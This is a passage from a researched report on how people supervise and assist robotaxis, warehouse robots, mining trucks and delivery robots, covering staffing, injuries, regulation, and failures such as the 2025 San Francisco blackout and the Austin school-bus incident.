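| Zoox | Not given | Regular breaks and lunch |

Aurora's agents work four days, take three off, work three, then take four off, which averages 42 hours a week. May Mobility's agents spend just under seven hours of each shift on active work. Tesla's agents take three breaks, so they do their active work in four stretches that average almost two hours, compared with 75 minutes at May Mobility.

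None of the companies published error rates by hour of the shift, so outsiders can't tell which pattern works best. The classic vigilance experiments don't settle the question either, because their participants watched continuously for rare events, while most remote agents wait for requests. The number of requests may matter more than the hours. In Anthropic's test of people approving an AI agent's commands, those who had already handled 50 or more requests stopped fewer dangerous commands. If every Waymo ride produced one request that reached a person, each agent would handle 34 an hour and pass 50 within an hour and a half.

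The companies also try to prevent fatigue and distraction. Before every shift, May Mobility's agents answer questions about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses them. Their computers can't open general websites, and their phones stay out of reach. When a Waymo agent logs out, the software immediately stops assigning them requests, so a tired agent can stop working without leaving a vehicle waiting. Aurora lets agents report fatigue without punishment and take time off for it.

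Performance checks are harder to design than break schedules. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how often agents complete a request and how long they take. Time is easy to record, but someone has to work out the right answer before they can judge correctness. If managers put too much weight on speed, agents have a reason to approve proposals without studying them.

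May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires more training before the agent can return. Waymo's policy protects the next vehicle, but it may discourage agents from reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Waymo didn't disclose how often agents lose their certification.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's training and daily operations, including a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres. It confirmed that they followed an industry guide to remote assistance, which comes from a consortium of companies in the field. Aurora led the work on the guide's definitions. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has the procedures it describes, but Waymo's summary of the audit contains no figures for wrong or late answers.

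### Senior teams and busy periods

Waymo sends its most complex cases to an Event Response Team of senior agents, all based in the United States. They respond to collisions, speak to police and passengers, and arrange towing. About half of Waymo's agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. If the 70 agents on duty are split the same way, the senior team has at most about 35 people on duty for the whole fleet, and possibly far fewer.

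Dividing agents into specialist teams loses some of the benefit of pooling, because spare agents on a team that checks whether cars are clean can't help with a collision. The company has to plan for the busiest hour of each team separately. The division is still sensible when a mistake could hurt someone.

Another objection to the overseas staffing, from Markey's office, is that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence and may not know American road rules. Waymo says it trains them in the rules of the places where its cars drive and certifies them for each type of request. A licence test is a useful minimum, but it doesn't test whether someone can interpret a scene through a car's cameras. A comparison of error rates between the centres would be better evidence for either side, but Waymo has not published one.

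Zoox tracks its agents' utilisation in real time to decide when to reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more agents or move requests to another centre. Reducing availability limits demand for assistance without making the cars more willing to take risks, but it works slowly because cars already carrying passengers may still need help. Zoox didn't give the level of utilisation at which it acts.

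Waymo can transfer work between its four centres if one fails. This protects against a fire alarm or a broken connection at a centre, but not against an event in a city that causes hundreds of cars to request help at the same time.

### Delivery robots, picking arms and service robots

Firms that run sidewalk delivery robots often advertise the percentage of work their robots do without help. The figure means little unless the firm says what it is a percentage of. Suppose 40 robots each make two deliveries and cross 20 roads an hour, each request for help takes two minutes, and the firm reports 99 per cent autonomy. Operators would spend 16 minutes an hour helping if 1 per cent of crossings led to a request, but less than two minutes if 1 per cent of deliveries did.

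| What the 99 per cent refers to | Help needed by 40 robots | Share of one person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Operating time | 24 minutes an hour | 40% |
| Road crossings | 8 requests an hour | 27% |
| Deliveries | Fewer than 1 request an hour | 3% |

The percentage also depends on what counts as help. A robot may finish a delivery without contacting the control room because a passer-by lifted it over a kerb. A firm that counts only remote interventions would record that delivery as fully autonomous.

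A warehouse picking arm can use remote help in a similar way. When the software has low confidence in a grasp, the arm sends a picture to a remote crew, and someone marks a better place to grip. Suppose an arm makes 600 picks an hour and requests help with 1 per cent of them, and each answer takes ten seconds. Forty arms would then keep one person busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If a new type of packaging doubled the requests, they would create 80 minutes of work every hour, and all the arms handling that product would be affected at once.

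A picking arm bolted to the floor can usually wait safely, so a late answer only reduces output. The crew can therefore let requests queue, which would be unacceptable for a car stopped in a junction, where a delay can endanger traffic. An arm can also put the difficult item aside and continue with the next one.

When a service robot, such as a cleaning robot in a hotel, needs help, the first decision is whether the problem requires physical help on site. Someone nearby can move a chair out of its way in seconds, while a remote technician is better placed to correct a faulty map. Sending every request to the technician first would delay fixing the simplest problems, and sending them all to hotel staff would interrupt people who have other work and may not know what the robot is about to do.

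### Rules on remote operation

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Of the state rules that apply to these companies, California's are the most detailed. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They cover both test vehicles and vehicles in commercial service.

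The rules don't set a maximum number of vehicles per agent. A company must explain to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides the number of agents it needs at a given time. It must also report the average and maximum latency between its vehicles and its agents, and describe how it tested that the vehicles can handle those delays. This approach fits the evidence better than a fixed ratio, provided officials ask for the request rates and check the calculations. According to Human Progress, China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened that rule. At that ratio, Waymo's February fleet would have needed 1,000 operators.

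Remote assistants in California need a valid driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can keep using remote assistants in the Philippines. Remote drivers face stricter requirements, including a state permit, at least three years with a licence and no drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour period. The rules set no such limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles or for remote assistants.

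The company must also give assistants a way to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. The vehicle may still reject an assistant's suggestion to proceed.

Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records further requirements that took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies with lighter vehicles must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. During the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. Companies must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. The rules set no equivalent of the 30-second limit for answering a vehicle's own request.

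California has also replaced disengagement reports, which recorded each time a test driver or safety concern caused the automation to disengage, with reports of immobilisations. In an immobilisation, a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or remotely. Companies must state how long each stop lasted, whether the vehicle blocked emergency services and whether several of their vehicles stopped at once. The reports will document some of the worst failures of remote assistance, but the definition excludes a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes while waiting for an agent and then drives off on the agent's advice.

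## Studies of workplaces where people and robots mix

The supervisor of a mixed fleet directs people as well as robots, unlike a remote agent for driverless taxis. When a robot jams, the supervisor decides whether another robot, a picker or a technician should finish its job. The supervisor closes the area before sending someone to the stuck robot, and acts on any warning that person radios back.

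This work can quickly use up a supervisor's spare time. The 40 warehouse robots send about 58 requests an hour, and handling them at 40 seconds each keeps the supervisor busy 64 per cent of the time. If eight of those requests needed a technician inside a robot area, the supervisor would have to close the area, brief the technician and reopen it. At three minutes for each of those eight, the 58 requests would take 57 minutes of every hour.

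Most of the evidence on mixed workplaces comes from interviews at single sites and from injury records. It shows how robots affect the people around them, but rarely how a supervisor handled a particular request.

### Mobile robots in a Volvo factory

*Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes six robots that carry exhaust mufflers to an assembly line at Volvo. Each trip covers 150 metres of floor shared with pedestrians and manually driven vehicles, and the robots make up to 130 trips a day. Fifteen ceiling cameras track the robots and detect obstacles, and a central computer sends the robots their routes. The robots carry no cameras, but each has a short-range radar and a bumper that trigger emergency braking.

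The robots slow down or stop for an obstacle but never steer around it, so workers have to keep the routes clear. Anyone nearby can press a button on a robot's handle and move it by hand. After the worker switches it back, the robot returns to its route. If one trip in 20 needed this, workers would do it six or seven times a day without sending a request to a control room.

Two months after the field test, researchers surveyed and interviewed eight people who had worked closely with the robots. The four operators found the robots useful for deliveries and generally felt safe. The four forklift drivers found them hard to spot and sometimes unpredictable, and reported a high mental workload. They also complained of delays, a lack of training and not knowing what a robot was doing. Both groups found the robots interesting, but saw more benefit for the company than for themselves.

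A study of eight people at one plant can't show how common these problems are. The result is still credible, because Volvo helped to fund and write the paper, which rates the safety of Volvo's own system as unsatisfactory. The study also shows that a count of completed deliveries is a poor measure of success, because it records that the operators got their mufflers but not that the drivers had to watch for six more vehicles.

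Brorsson and colleagues recommend making the robots more visible, displaying their status, training each group of workers separately and setting clear traffic rules. Research on robot movement may be of limited help with the details. *But where are you going?*, a paper from Amazon, notes that most of this research was done in laboratories or public spaces, and that other factors may matter more in industry.

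Asking workers before the robots arrive may give too favourable a picture. Heinold, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *OSH related risks and opportunities for industrial human-robot interaction*, asked 27 workers at three European manufacturers what they expected from robots, and the answers were mostly positive. A site should ask again after a few months and include people who share the floor with the robots but don't work with them directly.

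### The people behind Seoul's delivery robots

For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks observing delivery robots in two districts of Seoul. They walked alongside the robots and interviewed the company's field operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses. They also spoke to more than 30 people who regularly shared space with the robots, including couriers, sanitation workers and residents.

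The robots appeared to travel alone, but field operators in casual clothes followed them with phones and controllers, adjusting their routes and fixing faults. In the mornings the operators drove the robots manually to their waiting places. When a customer collected an order, the operator hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer struggled.

Shop staff took on work that motorcycle riders used to do. They carried orders outside, loaded them into the robots and split large orders between several robots. They also had to watch a separate app, and if they were slow to respond, the delivery platform sent repeated alerts or made automated calls. One worker, alone at the counter, couldn't keep up with the alerts. Some shops stopped accepting robot orders at busy times, which was probably the most effective control they had.

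Passers-by helped too. One shopkeeper said that when a parked bicycle blocks a robot, "it just waits until someone moves it." The robots honked at or spoke to people in their way but silently went around dogs, signs and boxes. They could evidently make a detour, so asking people to move was partly a design choice.

Both districts are state-supported test areas, where a company may use more staff than it would in a commercial service. A building manager said he recognised a "test day" by the young man following the robot, which suggests that some robots travelled without a follower. Cheon and Shin identify who does the hidden work, but they did not count interventions per delivery, so a company cannot tell from their study whether the robots save any labour overall.

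### Injuries and pace in robotic warehouses

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 US Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

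According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries included broken bones and falls that kept people off work. Non-severe injuries included sprains and repetitive-motion problems, which often led to lighter duties but no time off. Non-severe injuries rose most in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to this faster pace. If a picker handles twice as many items and the injury rate per worker rises by 77 per cent, the injury rate per item falls by more than a tenth. The company could report this as an improvement even though each picker would be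 more likely to get hurt.

A report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites the report's finding that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54 per cent more than the company's other sites. The Center counts an injury as serious if it leads to absence or lighter duties.

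That definition could explain much of the conflict. Suppose an ordinary warehouse has, per 100 workers, two injuries that cause absence and three that lead to lighter duties. With the changes that Burtch and colleagues found, those rates would become 1.2 and 5.3. Injuries that cause absence would fall by 40 per cent, but the combined rate would rise by 30 per cent, from 5 to 6.5.

The robots were not assigned to sites at random, and robotic sites may also differ from other sites in size, age or the goods they handle. Both findings probably reflect fast picking more than collisions, since many of Amazon's robots worked behind fences. A supervisor who sees only collision alerts would therefore miss the main source of injuries. Rotating pickers between tasks and lowering their targets on peak days would address those injuries more directly than a better obstacle detector.

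### Injury findings across industries

National studies also have conflicting results. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises research on the United States, Germany, Norway and South Korea, and *Pain or Anxiety?* (2023) covers China. The table gives the results for workers more exposed to robots.

| Country | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
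| United States and Germany | Work-related injuries | Fewer |
| Norway | Doctor-certified sick leave in manufacturing | More |
| South Korea | Compensation claims per insured worker | Fewer, especially for permanent disability |
| China | Illness or injury | Less among less-educated and younger workers, no clear effect on others |

The Norwegian and South Korean results could both be right, because a strained shoulder may lead to sick leave without a compensation claim. Together they would match the Amazon pattern of fewer serious injuries and more minor ones. In Norway, the extra muscle and joint problems were concentrated among manual workers with routine jobs, and the extra injuries among technical maintenance staff, whose job is the most similar to that of a worker sent to a stuck robot.

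*Pain or Anxiety?* suggests that robots take over hazardous tasks and push less-educated workers towards less risky occupations. The average injury rate would then fall even if the people who still work beside the machines face the same danger as before.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* found 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which operators were hurt during robot-related work, 355 of them in manufacturing. This count is compatible with the fall in compensation claims because it leaves out the injuries that robots prevent, which can outnumber the few dozen they cause each year.

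Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues note in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* that injury records in the United States have no standard code for robots and don't describe how an incident happened. Researchers there could not use such records to count the people hurt while answering a robot's alarm.

### Driverless trucks in mines

Driverless haul trucks began commercial work at surface mines in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a report funded by the US workplace-safety research agency NIOSH. The report cites a count of 1,070 such trucks worldwide in 2022. The journalist Scarlett Evans later cited a count of more than 3,800 from a different data company.

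Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 safety incidents at a Western Australian mine that used both driverless and staffed trucks. Over five financial years, the driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, 11 per cent fewer than the staffed trucks' 968.

That gap could be due to chance. Even if the 998 incidents were divided equally between the two kinds of truck, which would make the comparison most precise, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 21 per cent fewer incidents for driverless trucks to 1 per cent more, treating the incidents as independent. Reporting may also differ, because a driver can leave out a minor skid that a driverless truck's software would record. The rate also doesn't measure one clear benefit of driverless trucks, that they have nobody in the cab to injure.

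The change in hazards is more informative than the change in the rate. The most common hazard involved the driver's awareness when trucks were staffed, but the condition of the road when they were driverless, including objects that the truck did or did not detect. Pascoe (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 people at a Western Australian mine and found that their remaining work included clearing detected objects, calling trucks into the loading area and building the virtual model of the mine. They had also developed local workarounds for situations the designers had not planned for.

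In *The Future of Skills in Mining Automation Control Rooms*, Chirgwin (2022) observed and interviewed ten controllers responsible for 100 driverless trucks. The main problems included high mental workload, handling several tasks at once, staying vigilant and knowing how far to trust the system. The ten may not all have worked at once, so the study doesn't establish a ratio of ten trucks per person, and it gives no workload scores. Chirgwin also helped write Australia's first national training course for mine controllers, and so had an interest in finding a need for training. The study's explanation for the problems is still plausible: manufacturers taught controllers to use particular products but taught them little about attention or working with several systems at once.

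A Swedish case study found a similar shift. Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026) describes Erik Lund's doctoral thesis, for which he studied an autonomous transport system in a mine and interviewed designers of mining technology. Operators drove less and spent more time monitoring, interpreting and intervening across the whole system. The work became safer but risked becoming more rule-bound and less social. A supervisor who rarely talks to the people on the ground may also hear fewer of their warnings.

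Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States. They concluded that automation would probably improve safety overall, but that existing standards and guidelines pay too little attention to how people and technology work together. The University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) repeats the criticism. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend that operators and others affected by a system help assess its risks during design, when changes are still cheap.

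Keeping people and machines apart remains the most dependable protection. At the Finch diamond mine in South Africa, an access-control system kept unauthorised people out of the area where automated vehicles worked. Such a system doesn't rely on a controller noticing someone in time, but it needs a reliable way to let technicians in, because Haight and Burgess-Limerick list unauthorised entry among the failures.

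### How a request can move risk and effort to the floor

A supervisor can clear a robot's request from the screen by sending someone to deal with the problem, which sometimes puts that person in danger.

Schoonover and colleagues describe a death at a water-bottling company in 2015. A driverless forklift sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an object in its path. Investigators believe a 45-year-old dock coordinator was bending or kneeling beneath the raised forks, outside the sensor's view, to remove a piece of plastic stuck to them. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift restarted by itself and the forks came down on him. The manufacturer's instructions called for using the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and investigators believe he had not done so.

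Automatic restart is reasonable after a picker steps into a robot's path and out again, but dangerous when the robot's alarm has called someone to work on it. A robot that signals for physical help should therefore stay locked in a stop until the helper confirms that they are clear. Training is a weaker remedy because workers have to follow it every time, even at the end of a long shift.

Effort shifts in the same way, though less visibly. Suppose the warehouse supervisor answers ten requests an hour by asking a nearby picker to free a jammed tote. Each answer takes the supervisor 40 seconds and the picker four minutes. The system records ten quick responses, while the pickers lose 40 minutes of picking time. If their targets stay the same, they have to hurry to catch up, the condition Burtch and colleagues link to injuries.

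The cost of a request should include the picker's time. At $30 an hour, four minutes costs $2. Adding that to the $2 already assumed for a tote request raises the threshold for asking from an 11 per cent chance of a jam to 22 per cent. The site should also lower the picker's target for that hour, because a correct threshold doesn't make up for the four minutes the picker lost.

### Who should assign the work

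Software can divide routine work between people and robots faster than a supervisor can. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment that randomly divided pickers at an Alibaba warehouse into two groups. One group received its picking lists from a machine and the other from a person, although both followed the same rule. Workers considered the machine fairer and picked 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently with it.

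Since the rule was the same, the gain can't have come from better assignments. Workers may have suspected the person of favouritism. The result might not last if the software began giving some people heavier work and nobody could explain why.

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human–Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) compared ways of allocating tasks in laboratory teams of people and a robot. The robot allocated tasks more efficiently than people did, and participants preferred to let it. When people allocated the tasks, they tended to take on too much of the work themselves if a teammate was a robot. A busy warehouse supervisor might similarly give work to a reliable picker instead of waiting for a robot.

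Other evidence favours letting workers decide how tasks are allocated, as Tausch and Kluge found in *The Best Task Allocation Process Is to Decide on One's Own*. Heinold and colleagues add in their review that when a robot sets the pace, the effects can include exhaustion, irritability and lower job satisfaction. These results are compatible with the Alibaba experiment, which compared tasks assigned by a machine with tasks assigned by another person and didn't test letting workers choose.

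A sensible division would let software assign ordinary picking and transport, let workers swap tasks among themselves, and have the supervisor approve any job that sends a person into a robot area. None of these experiments involved physical danger, so they can't show who should approve those jobs. The supervisor is the better choice because a worker's radio warning may not have reached the software.

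### Workers' power to refuse and to stop a robot

Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, an employer may not penalise workers who leave a place because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. A technician who backs out of an aisle because a robot is still moving would have a strong case for this protection.

Stopping the robot is often more useful than leaving, because it also protects the next person. A stop button helps only if workers can reach it, know what it does and don't lose pay or miss a target by pressing it. The stop also has to stay in force. If the supervisor can cancel it remotely because the camera picture looks clear, a worker crouching behind a cart has no protection. Under US rules on repairing machinery, workers attach their own locks to the power supply, and normally nobody else may remove them. A robot could work the same way, so that only the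 worker who stopped it, or someone who has checked in person, can release it.

Some stops will be unnecessary, and each one delays other robots. But five stops at the same corner in a week probably mean that the robots pass too close or too fast there, even if all five were false alarms.

### What the rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, contains the most direct legal description of the supervisor's role. Where relevant, mobile machinery that works without an operator's constant involvement must have a "supervisory function", which lets a person receive information and give limited orders remotely.

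The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices must be working. The function must also warn of present or impending dangers and unforeseen situations that require intervention. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

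This comes close to a legal duty to escalate, but the regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor and no time limit for answering a warning. The duty to warn of impending danger is also hard to meet, because robot monitors in tests often raised alerts only after a failure had begun. The limits on orders leave it unclear whether a supervisor may approve a detour round a spill, which is more than a restart but less than driving the robot. Manufacturers will probably treat such approvals as part of the fleet software, separate from the safety function.

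Two international standards give more technical detail. ISO 3691-4, the driverless-truck standard that describes the virtual bumper, also covers how to prepare the areas where the trucks run. It excludes places open to people unaware of the hazards, so it would not apply to Seoul's pavements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots in its first part and their installation in its second, which now includes earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace. A mobile robot with an arm may need both standards, since ISO 3691-4 deals mainly with the vehicle and ISO 10218 with the arm. Standards are voluntary in themselves, but a manufacturer that follows those the EU formally recognises is presumed to have met the law.

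The EU AI Act applies to some of the same systems. Under Article 14, a person must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively, understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. The article specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A supervisor with two seconds per request could hardly provide this oversight, even with override and stop buttons. Employers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before putting such a system into use.

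The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats only some warehouse robots as high-risk. It covers AI that performs a safety function in machinery if the machinery needs an outside assessment. Route-planning software may fall outside this category if conventional equipment handles the protective stop. The Act separately covers software that assigns tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Software that sends the nearest picker to a jammed robot would probably not qualify, but software that chooses the picker with the best record of fast responses probably would.

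The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for software that manages workers and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A site buying robots now should check the amended text, because later negotiations covered both the dates and the treatment of machinery.

### Planning for a thousand humanoids

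Mixed fleets may become much larger. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years. Trials in working warehouses begin in 2027, and the companies will go ahead with the rollout only if the robots meet agreed targets for safety, productivity and operations. The first deployment would be in North America in late 2027.

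The number of people needed on the floor will depend on how often robots need a visit. If each of 1,000 robots needed five minutes of physical help every hour, that would occupy 83 people. One five-minute visit per robot in each eight-hour shift would occupy about ten. The robots would also be spread over many sites, so an idle technician at one warehouse could not help at another. The trials should therefore record the number and length of visits as well as remote requests.

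Protective stops are also more complicated for humanoids, because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on the person it stopped for, while a wheeled cart stays where it is. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep balancing. Until such rules exist, a site could keep people out of falling distance and require the robot to sit or brace itself before a technician approaches.

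## Incidents in which escalation failed

The best-documented failures of escalation involve driverless taxis, because they happen on public streets, where passers-by film them and regulators can demand an explanation. Warehouses can usually keep their failures private. Between December 2025 and November 2026, escalation failed at Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu at different points in the chain from a car's sensors to a person's response.

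### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and can usually cross without human help. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing to state regulators that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park the cars or call them back to depots.

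The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulators' definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all had happened at dark signals, they would amount to fewer than one for every four crossings. Stops at that rate can still block a street, because a car waiting at a junction holds up the traffic behind it.

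SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because cancelling rides does not clear cars off the road. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m., making it arrive 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers trying to report blocked roads called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

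The surge doesn't explain every obstruction. Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car in the way, more than two and a half hours before requests began to surge.

### Why a cautious rule failed at scale

Waymo introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment and says it worked in smaller outages. As a fleet grows, a rule like this can overload its agents even if each car sends requests no more often than before.

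Suppose each car normally occupies an agent 1 per cent of the time, and a blackout raises this to 5 per cent. The company employs enough agents to keep the chance of running short below 1 per cent on a normal day.

| Fleet | Agents busy on a normal day | Agents on duty | Agents needed in a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 800 cars | 8 | 15 | 40 |

The small fleet's three agents can barely keep up. The large fleet has 15 agents for work that needs 40, so its queue grows for as long as the blackout lasts. The company had hired fewer agents because it expected cars to need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once.

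The surge also began around sunset. Darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret, although Waymo did not list this as a cause in its filing. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the cars made more checks as they met more dark junctions, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, because the cars waited as Waymo had designed them to.

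The order in which agents answer requests may also matter. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent clears the fifth car in a line to proceed, that car still can't move until the first one does. Smith suggested that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests could make delays much worse than a shortage of agents alone would. He presented this as speculation, and Waymo's account neither confirms it nor rules it out.

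Waymo has since started alerting its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. One such decision can replace hundreds of questions about junctions. This should help in the next blackout, but the filing gives no figure for how often agents had told a car not to cross. If they often did, the update removes a useful check.

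Marking a blackout also wouldn't help much after an earthquake, when cars might encounter rubble, closed bridges and people in the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations. Both would add permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, which is consistent with the staffing calculation.

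### A wrong answer about a school bus

Answers came late in San Francisco, but in Austin, Texas, an agent gave the wrong answer. The order of events comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report dated 3 March by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed, and the agent, who was in Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

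The car's first decision was right, and asking for help made the outcome worse. Waiting would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could have led it to hit a child. This incident supports having a fixed safety class, in which no single answer can release a car that has stopped for a possible school bus.

The wording of the question may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions about the bus and its signals would have identified which fact the agent disputed. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing and assumed that the bus had finished loading. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the agent answered "no".

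A second agent could catch some of these errors, but two people looking at the same unclear picture will tend to make the same mistake. The car should therefore send a new picture with the second request.

Waymo had already tried to correct its cars' behaviour around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers cars that stopped for a bus and then moved off while its lights were still on or its stop arms still out. All the affected cars had received new software by 10 December. The January incident suggests that updating the car is not enough if an agent's answer can produce the same result. In March the NTSB was still investigating that incident, along with similar ones in Austin, and intended to issue safety recommendations.

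### Who is responsible for an agent's answer

The companies say that agents only advise and that the car can reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the Austin incident as evidence against this. The car had little basis for rejecting the advice, since its uncertainty had prompted the question.

Markey's office also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, and whether a slow connection showed the agent an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so the lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation. The NTSB's account does not rule out a slow connection.

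In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that the test should be whether a remote agent's decision can hurt someone, not whether the agent has a steering wheel. Agents may have to judge whether a light is red or whether a shape on a crossing is a person. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, but no injuries were reported.

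Koopman mainly worries that nobody may be held responsible for such a mistake. The agent was not driving, and the software that was driving acted on what a person had told it. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible, even when its software accepts bad advice. If the software can't handle a situation, he thinks it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. He warns against relying on the agent's liability, because the agent could then become a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main purpose is to take the blame for a machine's failure. He would still have negligent agents be legally accountable, and have companies log who answered each request.

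The Austin car was stationary until the agent replied, so the answer was clearly part of the cause, although the companies are right that software makes the final movement. It is sensible to hold the company responsible because it decides what the agent is asked and shown, how long the agent has to reply, and whether one answer is enough. The same reasoning applies when a warehouse supervisor approves a detour based on a poor photograph.

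Koopman's 2026 follow-up, *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, replaces the choice between driver and adviser with six roles, including "supervisor", "decider" and "responder". Regulators could then set requirements for each role according to how much it affects safety. The agent in Austin would presumably count as a decider.

### Why stopping is not always safe

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., and officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff. Early the next morning, police said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that over 100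 cars froze, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours.

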